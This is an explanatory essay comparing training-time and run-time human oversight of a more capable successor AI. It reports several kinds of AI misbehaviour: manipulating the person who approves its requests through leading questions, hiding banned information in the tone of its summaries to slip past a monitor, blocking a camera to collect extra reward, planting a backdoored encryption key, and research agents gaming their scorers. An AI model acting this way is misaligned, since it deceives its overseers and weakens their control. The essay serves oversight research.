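The rates depend heavily on what counts as bad. A supervisor can easily tell from the command that an agent is trying to send passwords to a stranger, but to judge whether the agent may delete a particular branch, it has to know what the user meant and whose branch it is.

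The experiment with testers suggests that a person and an AI reviewer together would catch only slightly more dangerous commands than the AI alone. The AI reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the AI alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers did worse on the commands that the AI missed, where the company would most need them, than on the rest.

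Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode and may have used manual approval for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

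### How quickly a supervisor can stop the successor

When the successor asks for permission, it can't act until the supervisor answers. But it carries out 99,000 of its daily decisions without waiting. For those, the supervisor can only watch and intervene, so how quickly it intervenes matters a great deal.

OpenAI announced a central stopping system, Control Room, in November 2026. Whenever one of the company's research jobs needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that up to 35 seconds can pass between a stop order and the end of the model's output. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores earlier permission checks to help it handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, which stops the models.

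The company's successor AI makes about 40 decisions in 35 seconds. That pace may be acceptable for restarting servers, but not for deleting databases. Stopping the AI's output also doesn't cancel commands it has already sent.

People can take much longer to decide to stop an AI than the switch takes to stop it. When an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the automatic stop then did not work as expected and staff were unsure whether to end the run. Someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have saved little of that time, because nobody had decided to use it. The successor would make more than 10,000 decisions in two and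 a half hours.

Detection can also be slow. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI reviews the activity of its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, but the successor could still make about 2,000 decisions between checks.

### Harm that no single decision contains

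The catch rate assumes that someone can identify an individual decision as bad, which nobody can do when a situation deteriorates in many small steps, as Christiano warned it could. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) examine the same problem in an agent that answers, schedules and declines dozens of items an hour in a research leader's correspondence. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but a periodic summary may reveal a problem only after the damage is done.

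The company's successor could leak customer records in four ordinary steps, even without intending to. On Monday it copies the records into an archive for backup. On Tuesday it moves the archive to a shared folder to save space. On Wednesday it gives a supplier access to the folder, which also holds the supplier's contracts, and on Thursday it turns on automatic synchronisation. A supervisor might reasonably approve all four requests, particularly if hours of other requests come between them.

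A reviewer is more likely to catch a bad decision if it considers a longer stretch of activity. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat a chain of joined commands as one action, and to examine a script the agent has written before allowing it to run. This prevents an agent from hiding a deletion inside a harmless-looking command, but a series of steps spread over four days is harder to recognise as a single action.

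Baum and colleagues want people to set the limits before the agent starts work. These people would write down the agent's rules, its values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask, then inspect the results and revise the document. For the leak, a useful condition would be "ask before anyone outside the company can reach customer data, by whatever route". Because this condition concerns the state of the network, it applies however many steps the successor takes. But someone must think of it beforehand, and engineers who must imagine every dangerous outcome face much the same difficulty as those who design simulated lives.

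### Influencing whoever approves

A live supervisor can also be persuaded, and the successor usually writes the request for approval. It can describe a deletion as routine, fail to mention the invoices, or ask late on a Friday. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. An agreeable successor may therefore win approval more easily without making better decisions.

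Anthropic designed its AI reviewer so that the agent can't argue that an action is safe or claim that the user has already agreed. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but none of the agent's explanations. It did worse in tests when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier commands. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent more chance to influence the reviewer.

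This conflicts with the lesson of the partially observable off-switch game, in which the human made better decisions after learning what the AI knew. Without the results of earlier commands, Anthropic's reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a real list or made it up. The company supervising the successor can avoid much of the conflict by getting the facts from a source other than the successor. For example, the approval screen could list the files in a backup directly, next to the date of the last verified copy. Anthropic later improved its reviewer similarly, by giving it information such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work.

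Theoretical work on learning a reward online, meaning while the system is already acting, explains why a successor might want to influence the answer. Suppose the successor needs disk space and doesn't know whether the company wants an old backup. The chances are even. Deleting the backup earns 10 points if the supervisor says yes. If the answer is no, the successor must find space elsewhere, which earns 4. A neutral question gets the answer that the company would really want, so it is worth

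0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

A leading question always gets a yes when the company wants the deletion, and gets a yes 80% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a yes rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the question is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

The successor gains 2.4 points by asking badly, although the company's wishes haven't changed. Theorists call such a learning process riggable because the learner's behaviour can change which goal it should expect to learn. In this example, the process would be unriggable if the chance of learning "delete" stayed at 0.5 whatever the successor did.

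A different score removes the incentive to ask the leading question. Suppose the successor earns 10 points for a deletion the company really wants, −20 for one it doesn't want, and 4 for finding space elsewhere. The successor now treats the answer as evidence about a fact it can't change. A neutral question reveals that fact, so asking it is still worth 7 points on average. After a yes to the leading question, the chance that the company wants the deletion is only 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, so deleting would be worth about −3.3 points on average. The successor does better finding space elsewhere whatever the answer, so the leading question is worth only 4 points.

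Like the off-switch game, this solution needs a successor that already cares about the company's wishes, and one that accurately understands how its wording affects people. If engineers train it on approvals alone, they give it the first kind of score. Freezing the weights before deployment prevents new habits of this sort, but the successor keeps any that training has already rewarded.

### Asking less often and in better places

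Defenders of run-time supervision can accept most of these measurements and still object that reviewing a stream of small requests is a poor use of a supervisor. Anthropic found that users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. The successor might therefore submit 20 maintenance plans a day instead of 1,000 separate requests. A plan to move customer records to a folder shared with a supplier would reveal the leak that the four small steps concealed.

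People may have rejected those plans because they preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they noticed more danger. A supervisor who approves a plan also learns little about how the successor will carry it out. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan. The company would need a program to compare each action with the approved plan and refer any departure for review, and would again face the problem of setting r.

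Another reply is to make more actions reversible. The successor could move unwanted backups to a separate store for 90 days, where it can't erase them. A wrong approval then does no permanent harm if someone notices within that time that the files are missing. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating human attention just before changes that are hard to reverse, and warn that restoring a code repository doesn't recall a message the agent has sent. Of the 63 research papers and technical documents about AI agents they examined, 37 clearly described how to monitor the agent, but only 6 clearly showed where a checkpoint stood and only 2 clearly showed how to recover from a mistake.

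Anthropic's Claude Code team relies on selective human review and on being able to reverse bad changes. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, AI reviewers examine every proposed change, and a classifier then decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Staff usually use new features before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share later reversed fell by over 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes. The reversal figures also exclude faults that nobody noticed.

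AI reviewers can also help by choosing what the human supervisor reads, but their effect on the catch rate depends on where they are placed. Suppose the company puts one with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate between its existing rule and the supervisor. The supervisor's daily reading falls from 1,000 requests to about 11, most of them bad. But a bad decision is now stopped only if the rule, the AI and the supervisor all catch it. Even if the supervisor still refuses 90% of the bad requests, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.83 × 0.9, or about 60%. If the AI instead replaces the rule and reads all 100,000 decisions, the supervisor receives about 408 requests, of which 8.3 are bad, and the catch rate is 0.83 × 0.9, or about 75%. That is slightly better than the original 72%, with less than half the reading.

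Whichever arrangement it chooses, the company can measure its supervisor's refusal rate as Anthropic measured the testers', by planting dangerous requests that do nothing if approved. Ten a day would give it 300 results in a month, enough to tell a supervisor who refuses 90% from one who refuses 80%. Planting requests would also make bad ones more common, which might help the supervisor stay alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognise their own fatigue, and the company could use the planted requests to find out how long each shift should be.

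## Judging a successor that knows more than its supervisor

Planted requests can show whether a supervisor is paying attention, but not whether the supervisor would recognise a danger that nobody at the company understands, because someone has to understand a danger to plant it. As the capability gap grows, the successor will do more work that its supervisor can't follow. For example, if it rewrites the rules that spread traffic across the company's servers and no engineer can explain why the new rules work, even a rested and careful supervisor will struggle to judge them.

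### A finished life or a proposed act

Scoring a finished simulated life seems easier than approving an act in advance. For example, after a simulated week, the supervisor can see that the new rules cut delays by a third and that every server stayed up.

However, a bad life can look good to the supervisor who scores it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that rewarding only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained, so an agent may find a shortcut among them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. The company's successor might first reduce what the monitoring software records, then make a quick repair that fails in ways the software no longer records. A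 supervisor who scores the life sees a clean record at the end, while one who has to approve the first step only has to decide whether recording less is a good idea.

Training also makes a supervisor's blind spot more harmful. Suppose honest lives score 0.8 on average, while one life in 1,000 contains a trick that the supervisor can't detect and scores 1. Assume for simplicity that each round of training makes a strategy more or less common in proportion to its score. The odds of the trick then rise by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 each round, and after 31 rounds about half of all lives contain it. At run time, a supervisor with the same blind spot would let the trick through every time, but the successor wouldn't learn to use it more often.

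Scoring an agent's life after it ends still involves some prediction. Christiano points out that nobody can train an agent by waiting 40 years to see the effects of its decisions, so the reward has to include the supervisor's forecast of later effects.

Christiano also suggests asking the supervisor to compare two actions instead of scoring each one. If the supervisor estimated how happy Alice would be in a year with and without a cup of coffee today, then subtracted, the errors in the two estimates would be much larger than the effect of the coffee. Asking directly which choice is better should avoid much of this noise. A run-time supervisor could also compare options by asking the successor for two plans.

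A supervisor can more easily judge a successor's finished life when the results come quickly and are hard to fake, and a proposed act when the harm is visible in the act itself. Sometimes the supervisor can't judge either well enough, because the successor knows something the supervisor can't find out.

### When only the agent knows

Christiano uses Daniel Dewey's term "the reward engineering problem" for the difficulty of choosing rewards so that the behaviour that receives the most reward is also good. He simplifies the problem by assuming a judge who is smarter than the agent, makes good decisions and can examine each transcript for any length of time. Even with these assumptions, he finds serious faults in the three basic approaches.

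One approach is imitation, in which the agent learns to behave like the judge. Suppose the judge stacks blocks quickly and 99% of the towers stand. A clumsier agent that copies this speed will knock its towers over. It could succeed by stacking slowly, but the judge never does that, so the agent has no example to copy. Imitation has a different drawback when the successor is more capable than its supervisor, because the successor would learn to do the job only as well as the supervisor does.

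Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what the judge wants from what the judge does. But a judge who always builds towers that are both tall and stable gives no evidence about which matters more when the agent can't achieve both. The inferred reward must also evaluate the agent's behaviour, so it has the same problems as a judge who scores that behaviour directly.

Direct scoring fails when the judge lacks the agent's knowledge. In Christiano's example, someone asks an agent for an original picture, and it slightly changes an existing one. The agent only had to look at one picture to do this, but the judge would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure that it is original.

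This is the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition for direct scoring to work. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y, and B(y) the judge's score. The score must be an efficient estimate of the value from the agent's point of view, which means roughly that

E[U(y) − B(y) | what the agent knows] = 0.

If the agent can predict the judge's mistakes, it may earn more reward by choosing actions that the judge overrates. The agent doesn't need to plan this, because training will reinforce any line of thought that happens to trigger a mistake in the agent's favour.

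One of Arbital's examples applies easily to the company. Suppose the successor has to create a random encryption key. It could instead put a short phrase through a one-way function, which is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. The key would look random, but anyone who knew the phrase could recreate it. No supervisor, however intelligent, could tell this key from a random one by looking at it. Scoring a whole simulated life doesn't help unless someone uses the phrase during that life, and requiring permission doesn't help either.

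In some cases the agent can prove that its work is good. Suppose it solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over half the grid. Even if the judge finds other solutions, it may not know whether this half is part of a valid one, but the agent can prove that it is by showing the rest. A comment on Arbital's page notes that examples like the key are harder. No short proof shows that a key is good. If the key is bad, the phrase is a short proof of that, but only the successor has the phrase, and revealing it would lower the successor's score.

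The company could avoid this problem by generating keys on a separate device, but according to Arbital, such fixes probably don't extend to very different cases. Letting the judge see how the agent reached its decision would be a more general solution, but the judge would have to understand the agent's internal workings. Engineers could also train the agent to explain its actions, though a useful explanation sometimes lowers the score for the action it explains. The supervisor could also refuse everything it doesn't understand, but the company would then lose the new traffic rules and any other improvement that works for reasons only the successor understands.

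### Rewarding each step by foresight

Farquhar and colleagues propose a middle course. The supervisor judges one step at a time and without seeing its results, as when granting permission, but the training process uses the judgement as a reward. The method's name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

reward now + E[sum of later rewards].

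MONA replaces the second term with the supervisor's approval:

reward now + approval now.

Approval is the supervisor's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The successor can still learn long plans, but training rewards only steps whose value the supervisor can see in advance.

Suppose the company's successor first writes a test for a repair and then makes the repair. The supervisor can't tell an easy test from a thorough one and gives either a score of 1. The repair then scores 1 on the easy test but only 0.6 on the thorough one. The total is 2 with the easy test and 1.6 with the thorough one, so ordinary training favours the easy test. Under MONA, writing either test earns 1, so training doesn't favour the easy one. If the supervisor even slightly prefers thorough tests, the successor will learn to write them without the supervisor having to detect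 any cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, and it earned a high measured reward while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although each step was scored in the same way for both models.

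In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more doubt. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never raised an alarm. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

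The monitor didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the model hid nationality even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. A follow-up by the same team, *MONA three month later*, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly, so it found the hidden method more easily.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple grid with blocks and a hole. The agent is meant to push one block into the hole, and a camera then detects it and ends the run. An agent that plans further ahead can block the camera's view and push in both blocks for twice the reward. MONA prevented this. When the researchers let the agent plan over more steps, it became more likely to block the camera.

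The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. A supervisor who wants this protection therefore has to give up seeing how things turned out, which is one of the main advantages of scoring a finished life.

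This reduces performance, since a surprising move such as AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn, as it would be for approval-directed agents. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The coding model could still write a program that simply listed the expected answers, and any model could learn to flatter the supervisor into approving a step. Each step must be small enough for the supervisor to judge, which is harder to arrange as the successor becomes more capable.

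Later tests support the basic result but leave its practical value uncertain. In the follow-up, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing so. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original contrast using the team's released data, then replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour.

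| Training method | Runs with cheating | Runs completed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best pilot run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the cheating back. Any real supervisor will be imperfect, so the imperfect-supervisor case matters most for the company.

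### Using the agent to strengthen its supervisor

A supervisor too weak to judge the successor alone might be able to judge it with the successor's help. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes such a scheme for a person, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur.

1. Arthur proposes an action.
2. On some occasions, the system asks Hugh how he would rate it.
3. Before answering, Hugh can consult another copy of Arthur.
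4. Hugh oversees that copy in the same way, if necessary with help from further copies.
5. The system uses Hugh's ratings to train a model of his judgement, which rates Arthur's other actions.
6. As Arthur improves, so does the help it gives Hugh, and Arthur then learns from better ratings.

The scheme assumes that a weaker agent can oversee a slightly smarter one if it thinks for long enough. If so, each improved agent can oversee the next. At the company, an engineer who can't follow the new traffic rules could ask one copy of the successor to list what the rules change, another to find the server they would hurt most, and a third to argue against approving them.

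This would help with work that is merely complicated. It wouldn't help with the encryption key, because a copy that didn't make the key wouldn't know the phrase either. Critics of similar schemes also doubt that many short efforts can replace one long one. Some reasoning has to happen in order, and a helper who passes on a short summary may leave out what the next helper needs.

### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

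Researchers can test part of this idea with today's models by letting a weak model play the supervisor. Burns and colleagues set the pattern in 2023, in three steps that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes. They trained a small model on correct answers, trained a large model on the small model's answers, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

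PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that the students consistently did better than their supervisors, even when a version of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4.

The result doesn't always hold under distribution shift. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the simple version of the method then often leaves the student worse than its supervisor. They got much better results by combining several weak supervisors and learning which to trust. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the student and supervisor are closer in ability, which favours many small handovers over a few large ones.

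Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). They used a supervisor with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with about 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000.

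The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. A third, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct answers. Some trained many versions of a model and kept whichever happened to score best. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked, without using the weak supervisor. The researchers could recognise the cheating because they understood the task and could read the agents' work, but they expect future agents to produce ideas that are much harder to check.

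Researchers running these experiments also have the correct answers, which they need to calculate the PGR, so they can see when a method fails. But if the successor knows more than anyone who could mark its work, the company can't measure how much of the gap it has recovered. The experiments mostly test whether a student can learn more than its teacher knows, not whether a teacher can catch a student that behaves badly on purpose.

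### Ten handovers

If each AI system supervises its replacement, a mistake at any handover could affect every later system. Suppose each handover preserves good behaviour with probability 0.97, and the results are independent. The probability that ten in a row succeed is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

To have a 97% chance of getting through all ten, the company would need each handover to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

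Christiano replies to this kind of worry in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Stable self-improvement means that an agent can change itself and, with very high probability, keep pursuing the same goal. He thinks an AI that shared human values and reasoned as well as people could judge a proposed successor as it would judge any other consequence of its actions, so people wouldn't need to solve the whole problem in advance.

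He also argues that the chain of improvements is short. Ten improvements of 30% compound to a nearly 14-fold gain (1.3¹⁰), and by then the new systems would be so much better at designing AI that the original work would be obsolete. He therefore thinks in terms of tens of changes at most, not billions. Saving up small improvements until they add up to 30% would slow progress by less than a quarter.

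Combining these changes into larger ones shortens the chain further. For example, one gain of 69% can replace two gains of 30%. If each small handover succeeds with probability 0.97, both succeed with probability 0.97², or about 0.94, so one large handover is safer only if it succeeds more often than that. The evidence about capability gaps suggests that it may not.

Predecessors can also watch their successors at work. Suppose the predecessor catches two thirds of failed handovers early enough for the company to switch back to it. The chance of an uncorrected failure then falls from 3% to 1% per handover, and the chance of completing all ten handovers without one rises to about 0.90.

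Christiano points out that related changes often fail for the same reason, so their failures aren't independent. In the extreme case, one hidden fault determines whether all ten handovers succeed, and the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.97. But a predecessor may not notice a fault it shares with its successor. This makes watching less useful, so the company can't count on both benefits in full.

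Christiano worries most about a design error that gives the resulting AI a reason to hide it. He thinks such errors are probably much easier to avoid than ordinary bugs, because the system would have to behave almost exactly as intended while subtly pursuing something else. The successor that learned to keep its dashboard green shows how training could produce such a system by accident. Christiano also argued that AI design generally has no adversary searching for its weak points. That assumption is harder to rely on now that the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment have searched their scoring system for weak points and found several.

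### How a mistake passes on

The two forms of oversight pass on a mistake differently. Suppose the supervisor thinks the finance department's personal folders are clutter, not knowing that they hold the only copies of some contracts. Under training supervision, it gives high scores to simulated lives in which the successor clears out the folders, so the successor learns to clear them out. If the company later asks the successor to score its own replacement's simulated lives, it may reward the same habit. Each new system can then learn the mistake from the last one, and the engineers have to find the mistake and retrain the current system to correct it.

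When a run-time supervisor approves the deletion of one folder, the contracts in it are lost, but the successor's weights stay the same. If the finance department complains, the supervisor can refuse the next request. If nobody notices, the supervisor may keep approving similar deletions, but its replacement doesn't automatically inherit the mistake and can review the old approvals with more knowledge.

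This advantage disappears when the supervisor approves a change to the next system's training. If the successor proposes new scoring rules for its replacement and the supervisor misses a fault in them, the effects of that one approval can spread as far as those of a mistaken reward. The company should treat such a request as cautiously as an irreversible action, even if it could in principle reverse the change, because after several generations the systems that would have to notice the fault may all have been trained with it.

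### When to defer to AI systems

At some point the company may consider letting the successor choose and supervise its own replacement. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers may reach this point before they admit it. He imagines AI agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, as much work as 5,000 people could do in an eight-hour day. A person might still have to approve each new system but couldn't follow the work behind it, and so wouldn't know if the agents had faked their safety results.

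Clymer compares handing over to AI agents with the realistic alternative, in which tired and fallible people stay in charge. He argues that handing over is safer if the agents are at least as capable as the people they replace and are trustworthy, meaning that their behaviour in tests is representative of how they will behave afterwards. He considers capability easier to check. The agents could be trustworthy because they are well aligned, or temporarily because other AI systems monitor them and make it hard for them to misbehave together.

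Clymer hopes that trust can survive a long series of handovers if each change is small, because good systems would find and repair small faults in their successors. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a slight push but goes over the edge after a hard enough one. He says he doesn't know whether AI systems behave like this, but he expects them to be able to investigate the question as well as human researchers could.

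Critics doubt that anyone could establish the initial trust. If researchers catch an early system planning to behave well until it gets more power, and train it until the signs disappear, they may have removed the plan or taught the system to hide it. Clymer suggests training against one detection method and checking the result with another. His critics accept that some such methods exist, but warn that researchers could easily fool themselves. They disagree mostly about whether people can solve this problem for the first system, since Clymer agrees that everything after it depends on that.

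Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says the first system would also have to do good work on tasks that are confusing and hard to check, such as deciding whether a new system is safe. People can't easily train or test for this, because they would need to recognise the right answer. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems that start out sufficiently aligned, wise and competent make their successors more so. It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

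Redwood Research recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed for safety research and strategy. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be plotting against their developers. They could also be fast enough, since a system only as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times as quickly as they do. Given a good start, Redwood tentatively puts the chance that such systems would manage the risks at over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. However, most of its analysis assumes that developers have already ruled out plotting, and it considers deferring in a rush hugely risky.

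Developers have already handed AI models some alignment research whose results people can measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes Claude training other models by itself to do better on public tests of common faults such as deception and flattery. Claude's best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Like the PGR, these tests provide a score that people can check, but the hardest decisions about a successor have no such score.

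The company can also begin deferring to the successor one task at a time, as in the permission schemes that treat each skill separately. It could let the successor supervise its replacement's server restarts while people decide how to train the replacement. Redwood Research describes similar arrangements, in which people do the work that the AI can't yet do reliably, but expects human work to become too slow to keep up. The company would then have to decide whether to accept slower progress or hand over decisions it can no longer check.

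## What each form costs

Human work becomes too slow partly because it is expensive. Supervision during training takes experts' time before deployment, while supervision at run time takes it every day the successor works, so which costs more depends on how long the successor stays in service.

### A simple cost model

Training supervision costs, for each successor,

N × h + S,

where N is the number of simulated lives the supervisor judges, h is the time needed to judge one, and S is the work of building the simulation. Run-time supervision costs, for each day,

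D × f × m + W + G,

where D is the number of decisions, f is the share referred, and m is the time needed to review one. W is the cost of waiting for answers, and G is the cost of good actions that the supervisor refuses.

The company's figures are illustrative. Leaving out S, W and G for now, reading 20,000 lives during training at 30 minutes each takes 10,000 hours, or about five people's work for a year. A reward model already reduces this total, since reading the two million lives it scores would take a million hours. At run time, the supervisor reviews 1% of 100,000 daily decisions at three minutes each, which takes 50 hours a day. After 10,000/50 = 200 days, run-time supervision has taken as many hours as supervision during training, and from then on its total is higher.

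If a new successor arrives every 90 days and needs its own 20,000 judged lives, the total hours of live review never reach the total hours of training supervision. Training supervision then averages 10,000/90, or about 111 hours a day, more than twice as many as live review.

| Change to the example | Training (hours) | Run time (hours a day) | Days until totals meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |
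| Ten engineers spend a year building the simulation | 30,000 | 50 | 600 |
| Each review takes 30 seconds | 10,000 | 8.3 | 1,200 |
| The successor refers 0.1% of decisions | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| The successor refers every decision | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| The successor works for ten similar companies | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

Doubling D, f or m has the same effect, so the inputs that matter most are those that could be wrong by the largest factor. In the table, the share referred varies a thousandfold. The number of decisions can also grow enormously as the successor is copied, and each copy adds its own referrals. One set of simulated lives can serve any number of copies, but only as long as the new companies' networks resemble the simulated one.

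The model leaves out the damage from bad decisions that reviewers miss. At $100 an hour, the 10,000 hours cost $1 million, as much as one destroyed database in the earlier example. Cutting each review to 30 seconds saves more than 40 hours a day, but the saving disappears if hurried reviewers catch fewer bad deletions.

### Waiting and refusals

If one referral in ten keeps an employee waiting for 15 minutes, that adds 25 hours a day. If each of the supervisor's 20 mistaken refusals a day also takes someone an hour to sort out, run-time supervision takes 95 hours a day instead of 50, and the two forms' totals are equal after about 105 days.

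Waits get much longer when many referrals arrive together. Seven reviewers who each work eight hours can handle 1,120 referrals a day, which is enough for the usual 1,000. If a large fault produces 3,000 referrals in one day, 1,880 of them will be left over. The reviewers can clear only 120 of these a day on top of the usual 1,000, so they would need more than two weeks to catch up.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a similar problem one Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a driverless car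 safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively. Fewer requests make a backlog less likely, but the cars then make more of these decisions alone. The company could instead keep spare reviewers for emergencies, but it would have to pay them on quiet days too.

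### How much to spend on one judgement

Researchers disagree about how much time a supervisor can spend on each judgement. Davey (2016), in *Supervising AI Growth*, quotes Christiano as saying that a person could spend several hours analysing a decision that a machine made in one second. Davey compares this person to an amateur chess player who needs hours to understand a stronger player's move.

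Nobody could study every decision this way, so Christiano would choose those where feedback reduces uncertainty most. In his example, a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert for the first time. An evaluator studies the case and asks the owner about it, and the phone learns when to interrupt.

Christiano also proposed a way to supervise a working system with this limited human time. A summary of his research project in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) says that human control of each decision becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a scheme in which the system has only a very small probability of consulting a person about each decision. Otherwise, like an approval-directed agent, it acts on its prediction of the person's answer. One person can then oversee many machines and spend minutes or hours on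 each answer.

If the company consulted the supervisor about one decision in 10,000, the supervisor would make ten judgements a day. At two hours each, these would take 20 hours, less than half the time needed for the original 1,000 reviews. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends choosing these decisions at random and continuing to train on them, so that the training data stay close to the system's real work. But if ten of the successor's 100,000 daily decisions are bad, ten random checks a day will find a bad one only about once every 1,000 days. Checking unusual decisions instead should find more bad ones, provided that something can recognise which decisions are unusual. With either method, the successor would carry out the other 99,990 decisions each day without a person's permission.

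The opposing argument is that a training signal has to be cheap because training needs so many scores. A deployed system needs far fewer verdicts, such as whether to keep it running, so by one estimate each verdict could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a training score. Each verdict can also be based on a year or more of results. The company could spend 1,000 hours reviewing the successor's first year, including whether the auditors found all their invoices. Spending that long on each of 20,000 simulated lives would take 20 million hours.

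Christiano agrees there is a difference but expects it to be much smaller. He thinks developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans and train on them. He also argues that if training works for tasks lasting from one second to one month, it already works across about six orders of magnitude, and going from one month to two years adds only about one more. He gave close to even odds that useful long-term consequences would be too expensive for training.

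The company's old records would show how last year's plan turned out, but not how the successor's different plan would have. When the successor tries something no one has tried before, the company would have to simulate the consequences or wait for them, so it can probably measure more consequences after deployment than it can use in training.

### Four hours of Pong

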